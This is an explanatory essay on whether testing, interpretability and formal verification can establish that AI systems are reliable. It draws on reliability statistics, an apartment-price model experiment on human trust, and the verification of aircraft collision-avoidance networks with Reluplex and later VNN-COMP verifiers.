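# Whether inspecting the internals of an AI system can establish that it is reliable

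## What reliability, inspection and proof mean here

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. In a process called training, a computer runs the program on examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished program follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

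People who want to rely on an AI system can check it by testing it, which means feeding it inputs and judging the outputs, or by inspecting it, which means examining the numbers inside it and the activity they produce. Engineers call a check black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs, and white-box if it also uses the internals. Inspection is appealing because a neural network is stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can look up every number in it, whereas nobody can look up the state of every cell in a surgeon's brain. How useful that access is depends on what "reliable" means.

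### Two senses of reliability

The less often a system fails a stated requirement, the more reliable it is. Sometimes people express reliability as a failure rate over a stated range of use, such as fewer than one wrong reading per thousand chest X-rays of the kind a given hospital takes. At other times they want a guarantee that the system will meet the requirement on every input it is permitted to receive.

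A system can be reliable in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a program might have a single bug that only one odd input triggers. If that input almost never turns up, the program's failure rate is tiny, but it isn't guaranteed to work on every input, and an attacker who can choose the input can make it fail every time. A guarantee can also be close to useless if it leaves out most of the inputs the system will meet in practice.

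Both senses apply to ordinary software too. Butler and Finelli (1993) observed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out as hardware does. Its faults are there from the start, so in one sense a program is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs from the outside world arrive more or less at random, so its failures do too, at a rate that one can try to measure. That rate depends on both the program and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

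### How far testing goes

Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. How large could p be before a clean run of that length would be a surprise, if a surprise is something with less than a 5% chance of happening? Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

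p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 300 trials without failing, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about one in a hundred. To support the claim that it fails less than once in a billion trials, at the same confidence level, takes about three billion trials if none fails, and more if any does.

Statisticians call the formula the rule of three. Surgeons can use it when an operation has not yet led to a feared complication, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for any series of more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate for large n, provided the trials are independent.

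That condition is easy to break. A thousand rewordings of one question to a chatbot are nowhere near a thousand independent trials. The trials also have to be representative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, this means that testers must draw cases at random from an accurate picture of how people will use the system, the method for deciding pass or fail must be correct, and the future must resemble the past. It is hard to see how anyone could fully meet these conditions for a general-purpose chatbot, because users keep finding new uses for it.

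Even a valid bound can allow many failures. A million trials without a failure give an upper bound of three failures per million. For a service that handles a hundred million requests a day, that allows up to 300 failures daily. Whether this matters depends on how much harm each failure does.

### Why testing leads people to look inside

Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to be so rare that none should occur in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights, which implies a failure rate of no more than about 10^−9 per hour. Demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take around a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Butler and Finelli considered a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testing would take 1.14 million years with one copy of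 the system and 114 years with ten thousand copies, and noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they are found and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. But if the trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Progress slows because the easy bugs are found first. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

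Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If the versions fail independently, even moderately reliable ones can together form a very reliable system. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would also require testing for them, which brings back the original problem.

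Littlewood and Strigini also considered how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. If an observer knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand failure-free hours, the system therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand must already believe the odds are roughly even before the test begins.

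In aviation, that belief comes from examining how engineers designed and built the system. Testing is still needed, but the examination makes each hour without failure stronger evidence of reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby roughly estimate that if examination leaves the assessors 95% confident that a system has no faults, then n hours without failure make it likely that another 10n failure-free hours will follow. An aircraft type in its first year, with few copies flying, might need confidence over only 10^5 hours, for which 10^4 hours of tests would be enough. The flight record from that year then adds to the evidence for the next.

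This is the best older argument for looking inside, but it applies only where the requirement is strict. If one failure in a thousand is acceptable, a few thousand well-chosen tests will show whether the system meets that requirement, and nobody needs to inspect its internals. Its proponents Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that readers had credited them with hard numerical limits they never proposed. They wrote that faster computers had by then made far longer simulated tests possible, but that this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the rule for deciding what counts as a failure.

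Aviation's kind of examination requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby explain most clearly why one should look inside a system, but they consider that level of understanding infeasible for neural networks at present. They would instead put simpler, conventionally engineered safeguards around the network and trust the network itself as little as possible.

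Still, one reason to inspect a network, unrelated to billions of trials, is that it can give right answers for bad reasons. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Tests that used more photographs from the same fishermen would not expose this, but someone who could see what the network was responding to might notice it at once.

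### What there is to read in a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with the input, so seeing them requires running the network.

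Language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly use a design called the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer then updates these lists in two steps. In the attention step, each position in the text takes in information from earlier positions, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own weights. In the second step, a block of ordinary neurons processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

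Researchers who study these networks look for features and circuits. A feature is a unit, or a direction in the activations, that represents something a person can name, such as French text or a dog's ear. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation.

Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads, although some early work proceeded in the hope that each neuron would represent one feature. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. This works because most features are absent most of the time. For example, two neurons can serve as the axes of a plane, with three features as arrows pointing from the centre at equal angles. If only one feature is present, the position on the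 plane shows which one it is. If two are present, the position is ambiguous, but that seldom happens. Anyone who looks at one neuron alone, however, sees a mixture of features. Sharkey and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether superposition is strictly true or just a useful way to think, and that the field still lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature.

Everything inside a model can in principle be inspected, but in practice this access explains very little. A model with a billion weights is small by current standards, yet a person reading one weight per second without stopping would need about 32 years to read them all. The numbers alone would not explain the model's behaviour, because what any one weight does depends on the activations it multiplies and on everything that happens in later layers. Sharkey and colleagues set a more useful standard, defining understanding a network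 as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

### What a specification and a proof can settle

A guarantee requires a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. A general prediction of its behavior is not enough. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that claims must be explicit because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

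Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a requirement, which concerns the world, from a specification, which concerns how the system should behave. Suppose the requirement is that a car must stop before it hits a pedestrian. An engineer might specify that the controller applies the brakes whenever the detector reports an obstacle within 30 metres. The controller could meet this specification and the car could still hit someone the detector missed. Writing a specification for the detector as well would require saying exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to do that. The same problem arises for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. This may be a deeper obstacle than the size of the networks, because faster computers would not remove it.

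Formal verification is possible when a system has an exact specification. It means proving mathematically, usually by computer, that the system meets the specification for every input in a stated set. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs, analyzing whole ranges of inputs at once instead of trying them one by one. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A sound verifier may still fail to prove a true property, because it may run out of time or stop without an answer.

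If its assumptions hold, a sound proof establishes more than any number of tests can. But Littlewood and Strigini worried that people and programs can both make mistakes in proofs, and that a proof that turns out to be wrong leaves no basis for judging whether the true failure rate is very low or very high. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem. They considered it a more fundamental problem that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. They thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none where it did.

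In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini treat a proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the system has no relevant faults at all. This is different from a failure rate, such as one failure in a million. To estimate the probability of perfection, one would want to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and they remarked with some irritation that nobody was collecting this data.

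### Three routes to a model that people can check

Much current research applies tools to a model that has already been trained for performance. Researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess, or they start from a concept and search for the part that carries it. Some of the tools are neural networks, such as sparse autoencoders, which try to separate activations into features. This approach works on the models that people actually use and does not reduce their performance. But the resulting explanation is a hypothesis, and it can be appealing and still wrong. *Interpretability as Alignment*, by Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) of the company Lexsi Labs, strongly favours interpretability but warns of "explanation theater". It also concedes that detailed work on mechanisms takes a great deal of expert labour and does not scale to frontier models,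 the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

Engineers can also design a system to make a proof feasible. Johnson and Butler, writing about conventional aircraft hardware and software, argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only for systems designed with it in mind. For a neural network, this would mean choosing a size and structure that let a verifier finish checking it. Being verifiable in this way is separate from being understandable to people, and a network may have either property without the other.

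The remaining route is to build models that are legible by design. Linear models and decision trees are the old examples. Sengupta and colleagues want to extend the idea to large networks by using separable parts and fewer connections, and they accept some loss of raw capacity. Results so far are mixed. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many attempts to train networks towards readable activations have fallen short on performance, and superposition has returned anyway. A small linear model avoids these problems because it has only a handful of coefficients, and a person can redo the whole calculation by hand. If being able to read a model helps people judge when to trust it, the benefit should appear with small linear models.

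## An apartment-price model that people could read in full

A linear model multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues of Microsoft Research built one that prices apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) they tested whether seeing the coefficients helps people use the model well. The whole model is

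price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet comes to $840,000, and the real apartment with those measurements sold for $849,000.

A reader could find a weakness in the formula. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. It prices a 726-square-foot one-bedroom apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom and $1,516,000 with three, though few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in that space.

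### How the experiments worked

The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups worked with the formula above, and only one of them could see the coefficients. Two more groups worked with a longer model, again with the coefficients either visible or hidden. It also used the number of bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The last group had no model. (The researchers call these inputs "features", which is a different use of the word from the features inside a neural network.)

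Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The researchers gave the two models the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, and chose ordinary apartments for which the models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. So any difference in behaviour between the four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The error in the guess shows how well a person can simulate the model, and the distance between their own estimate and the model's prediction shows how closely they follow it. Following the model is usually wise, but where it is badly wrong, a large distance means the person has corrected it.

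Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other was the three-bathroom apartment described above, which the researchers had made up.

### Reading the model helped people predict it

The averages for the ten ordinary apartments were as follows.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate of the real price |
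|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who could read the short formula were by far the best at predicting its output. Those who could read the long one were the worst, behind even people who saw no coefficients, apparently because most people won't work through a nine-term sum for a payment of $2.50.

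People who could read the short formula did not follow it more closely than others followed the long, hidden model. They said they were a quarter of a point more confident in it on a five-point scale, but that difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

Participants with any model estimated prices far more accurately than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's figure. The model's average error on these ten apartments was roughly $180,000, based on the apartments listed in a 2018 preprint by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The four groups with a model differed in price error by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price, so being able to see inside the model hardly affected people's accuracy on ordinary apartments.

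### It made them worse at catching a large mistake

People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price for the made-up apartment with three bathrooms than those who did not. The researchers had expected the opposite.

The results were less clear for the real two-bathroom apartment, which sold for $649,000 but which the short formula valued at $1,190,000. People who saw the coefficients missed the true price by more than people who did not, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction. People with no model came closer to the true price than those who had one, so the model made estimates worse here whether or not people could read it.

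To check that Manhattan prices had not confused people, the researchers divided all prices by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new participants. The result for the three-bathroom apartment was the same.

A third experiment, with about a thousand people, measured trust differently. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model, then saw its predictions and could revise their prices. Weight of advice, the measure used, is the size of the revision divided by the original gap between person and model. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of one half. The researchers again found no reliable difference between the short visible formula and the long hidden model. People also did not follow the predictions more closely when they were labeled "Human Expert". This time, the people who saw coefficients were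 no worse than the others at correcting the model on the odd apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed that two effects had influenced the earlier experiments. One was information overload, in which the numbers on the screen drew attention away from the apartment and people overlooked its strange mix of rooms. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number that is in view. When participants gave their final estimate, they could still see their own guess at the model's prediction. Those who could read the short formula had correctly guessed a high prediction. Those who could not had often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, and this low guess pulled their own estimates towards a more sensible price. In the third experiment, the number in view was a price that each person had chosen after seeing only the apartment.

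The last experiment, with 800 people and only the short formula, removed that anchor by dropping the guessing step. Half of the participants also saw a warning, in red, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For the three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet, people without the warning gave an average of $1.43 million if they saw the coefficients and $1.32 million if they did not. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, people who saw the coefficients averaged $1.03 million without the warning and $0.89 million with it, while those who did not see them averaged $0.92 million and $0.84 million.

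Anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap remained without the guess. Overload fits the results, but a simpler explanation also fits: people may have absorbed the model's prices. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the short formula gave estimates for new apartments that were close to the model's predictions before they had seen those predictions. Someone who has learnt from the screen that a bathroom is worth $350,000 may accept the result because he believes it, and a warning could weaken that belief as well as redirect his attention. The researchers acknowledge that they recorded only people's answers and not how they reached them, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. On the smallest apartment, a gap of $50,000 remained after the warning, though it was not statistically significant.

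The warning gave participants help that ordinary users seldom have, because the people who wrote it already knew which apartments were odd. In practice, software would have to find the odd cases, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do so. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025), Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin propose a similar arrangement for AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision. A detector flags inputs unlike the training data, and a human operator then looks at the system's internals and decides whether to step in. The proposal is conceptual, and Flehmig and colleagues note that a detector that flags every kind of unfamiliar input can raise many false alarms, because a good system handles some of those inputs correctly.

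An easier remedy is to ask people for their own estimate before they see the model, and the third experiment gives some support for this. The researchers also suggest hiding the internals until a user asks for them, but they did not test this.

### Trained users and explanation tools

Training in data science does not seem to protect people from misplaced trust. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used two interpretability tools, InterpretML and SHAP. InterpretML includes a type of model that adds up a separate effect for each input, so users can look at each effect individually. SHAP takes a finished model and divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' summary of the study, the data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools.

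People who build models for a living do this partly because of confirmation bias, according to *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023). A data scientist who has spent a long time on a model already has beliefs about it and readily accepts an explanation that agrees with them. The review adds that users tend to take SHAP's charts at face value. It also describes a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists over-trusted explanations, especially from the most widely used tools, but this may be the same research, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

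These tools pose a risk that was absent from the apartment experiments. Participants there saw the model's actual coefficients, so the explanation could not be wrong. A SHAP chart is a summary computed afterwards, and it can mislead even a careful reader.

The legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, cite work on a "white box paradox", in which explanations raise people's trust in wrong recommendations. They conclude that regulators should put more weight on validation, by which they mean checking that a system's outputs are accurate and consistent. They would still require explanations where the cost is reasonable.

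Validating the apartment model on past sales would have revealed little of what matters about the bathroom flaw. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices in the sales data, which looks respectable. The researchers searched that data for an odd apartment on which both versions would make the same large mistake, but found none, so they had to invent one.

### What an auditor could do with the same formula

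The researchers themselves did find the flaw by reading the coefficients. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the strange apartments to exploit this. They remark that such analysis would have been harder with a black box.

The researchers and the participants saw the same formula but used it for different purposes. The researchers looked for inputs on which the model would fail, with no time limit. The participants priced a series of apartments for a fixed fee of between $1 and $2.50, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. The results therefore apply most directly to someone who glances at an explanation while making a decision, such as a loan officer with a queue of applications. Even that comparison is imperfect, because a loan officer knows more about loans than most participants knew about Manhattan apartments. The experiments give little reason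 to expect the same failure from expert teams who audit language models for planted faults.

Participants who could see the short formula were the best at predicting the model's output, which is one of the tests of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues propose. But seeing the formula also made people less likely to correct the model when it was badly wrong, which should worry auditors. Someone can know that the model will price an apartment at $1.5 million without knowing that the apartment is worth less. Recognizing the error takes knowledge of apartments that the coefficients don't contain, and nobody has an exact specification of the right price.

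Coefficients can also mislead people who do look at them closely. The long model has a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which compensates for the overlap between total rooms and bedrooms. It looks as if an extra room makes an apartment cheaper, and the researchers suspect that some participants took it for a mistake and trusted the model less.

Anyone can compute the short formula's output for every possible apartment, and a single absurd price is enough to prove that it does not work on all of them. Its failure rate depends on how often the apartments it misprices come up for sale, and the formula contains no information about that. If those apartments are as rare as they appear to be in the sales data, the flaw may cost a buyer or seller almost nothing in practice.

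Reading a model does settle some questions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention policymakers who want assurance that a model used in court decisions does not rely on race. If the model is linear, the policymakers can check whether race is among its inputs. To find out whether another input, such as a home address, is standing in for race, they would need data on who lives where as well as the coefficients.

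## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked by proof

Engineers can specify exactly some of what a collision-avoidance system must do, whereas nobody has an exact specification of the right price for an apartment. For example, the system must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. That statement is precise enough to prove or refute. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten such statements on prototype networks for unmanned aircraft, using a verifier they had written, also called Reluplex.

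### What the networks decide

The system, ACAS Xu, uses sensor measurements to determine whether an aircraft should keep its course or turn. Its developers first built it as a lookup table that maps measurements to advice. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing it with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, and the two speeds. Each has six layers with 300 units in total and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

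Engineers had previously tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, that many encounters without a failure would put the failure rate below about two in a million, provided the encounters were representative. The tests could not rule out failures on inputs between the tested ones.

### What Reluplex proved, refuted and failed to finish

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
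|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
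| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
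| 10. Intruder far away, previous advisory a strong turn: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Of 171 cases, each pairing one property with one network, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The finished cases took about ten days of computing. Nobody had to work out what any of the 300 units represents, unlike in proofs that start from a human explanation of the network.

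A refutation comes with an input that breaks the property, so engineers can look at what went wrong. The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable because the specification was stricter than it needed to be. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real fault in the network, because its output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

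Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, which means that changes to a given input below a set size do not alter the advisory. They tested five arbitrary inputs to one network. For one input, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could. For another, Reluplex took four hours to prove that even changes of up to 0.1 left the advisory unchanged. Proving the stronger property that small changes never have a large effect, whatever the input, requires comparing two copies of the network over all inputs, which they managed only for small networks.

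### How a verifier works

Each unit in these networks replaces a negative total input with zero, a rule engineers call ReLU. A unit is "on" if its total input is positive and "off" if it is negative, and a verifier has to account for both possibilities.

Take a network with one input, x, which can be anything from −1 to 1. One unit receives x, another receives −x, and the output is their sum:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

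Suppose that the output must never exceed 1.5.

The method that takes the least computation is to track intervals. Each unit's input is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1, and the sum is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x.

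A tighter method encloses each unit between straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Adding the lines for the two units gives

(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, so the output is at most 1 and the property holds. Replacing the exact rule with a simpler region that contains it is called a relaxation. The region can vary because any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU. Using slope 1 for one unit and 0 for the other proves only that the output is at least x, which could be −1, while using slope 0 for both proves that it is at least 0. Leading verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

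The verifier can also split the problem by the sign of x. If x is between 0 and 1, the unit that receives x is on and the other is off, so the output is x. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is off and the other is on, so the output is −x. Either way the output lies in [0, 1], which is the true range.

Lines were enough for this example, but often they are not. If the plus sign becomes a minus, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every x. With lines alone, a verifier can show only that the output is within 0.5 of the input. If it also splits on the sign of x, it can prove that they are equal.

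Most of today's strongest verifiers combine these steps in a loop called branch and bound. The program computes bounds for the whole input region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, splits the region or the state of a unit, and repeats this on each part, discarding a part once its bounds prove the property there. Because the bounds may be too wide but never too narrow, a failed proof does not show that the property is false.

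Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to search directly for an input that breaks the property. It treats the number entering each unit and the number leaving it as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a unit only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems within a four-hour limit, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

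### Why 300 units are a lot

Once every unit is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is a linear formula, like the one for apartment prices, and is easy to check. But 300 units have up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that checked a billion patterns per second would need more than 10^73 years to check them all.

Most of these patterns never occur. In the small example, the two units are never on together, so one split was enough to determine the state of both. On a larger scale, Katz and colleagues also often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined the states of all the others. Checking property 6 still took about 550,000 splits on a single network.

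No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that satisfies one set of linear limits produces an output that satisfies another. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

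To see why, write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0, so it computes "or". "Not c" is 1 − c. A network can compute one such expression for each clause and add the results. The total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach that number would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any program can.

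This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, since setting them all to one half would satisfy every clause. Katz and colleagues printed an expression to enforce a slightly relaxed form of this condition, but it also allows one half. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero does enforce the condition, because that expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The theorem still holds, but the mistake is the sort of human error in proofs that worried Littlewood and Strigini.

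NP-completeness concerns the worst case. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, infers from NP-completeness that formal verification is intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Recent competition results do not support such a firm limit.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

Verifier developers have competed annually in VNN-COMP since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that round and one withdrew. The next round had thirteen tools. Its main track contained 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

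Checking the ACAS Xu properties is now routine. Three tools settled all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu set, proving 139 and refuting 47, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The set includes property 7, which Reluplex never finished, and property 6, which took it 50 hours. Some of the speedup comes from better hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It settled 94% of the main track, or 91% without one large set of problems about very small networks. Its results on some of the sets were as follows.

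| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

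Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled every problem on it. Some of those problems allow only one pixel to change, which limits how much the bounds can widen, but others allow small changes to all 150,528 input values. The transformers are harder partly because attention uses more complicated arithmetic than ReLU. To help the verifiers, their designers had reduced the layers and attention heads and replaced a standard component. The designers had also removed problems that a simple method could solve, so 62% understates how often verification succeeds on these networks.

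For the vision transformers, the property is that the label of one particular image stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than 1/255. Proving this for a hundred images doesn't establish it for any other image. The proofs also don't show that the original labels were right, and these two networks classify only about 60% of test images correctly.

### Mistakes in the verifiers

Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype with a last-minute bug, returned 955 of these, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and the winner one. These totals are close to the data on false proofs that Littlewood and Strigini had found missing, but they also include invalid counterexamples to properties that may or may not hold.

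The true error counts could be higher. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. The set's designers had removed nearly all the problems for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten wrong results on other problems, so its perfect score needs confirmation.

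Two sets of problems exist to catch such errors. One contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary search methods. For the other, the designer used the link with 3-SAT, generating logical formulas whose answers he knew and turning them into networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gave wrong answers to 14 of these 100 problems.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. If such a program can write out each safety proof for a small, separate program to check, people don't have to trust its code. Ladner and colleagues name such checking as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require it.

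### The distance to frontier models

Companies now seldom publish the size of their frontier models, but OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. That is nearly 1,300 times the size of VGG-16 and more than two million times the size of the vision transformers in the table. Even if verifiers could handle a model that large, they would need a property to prove, and "the label of this image stays the same" has no obvious counterpart for a chatbot that writes pages of text.

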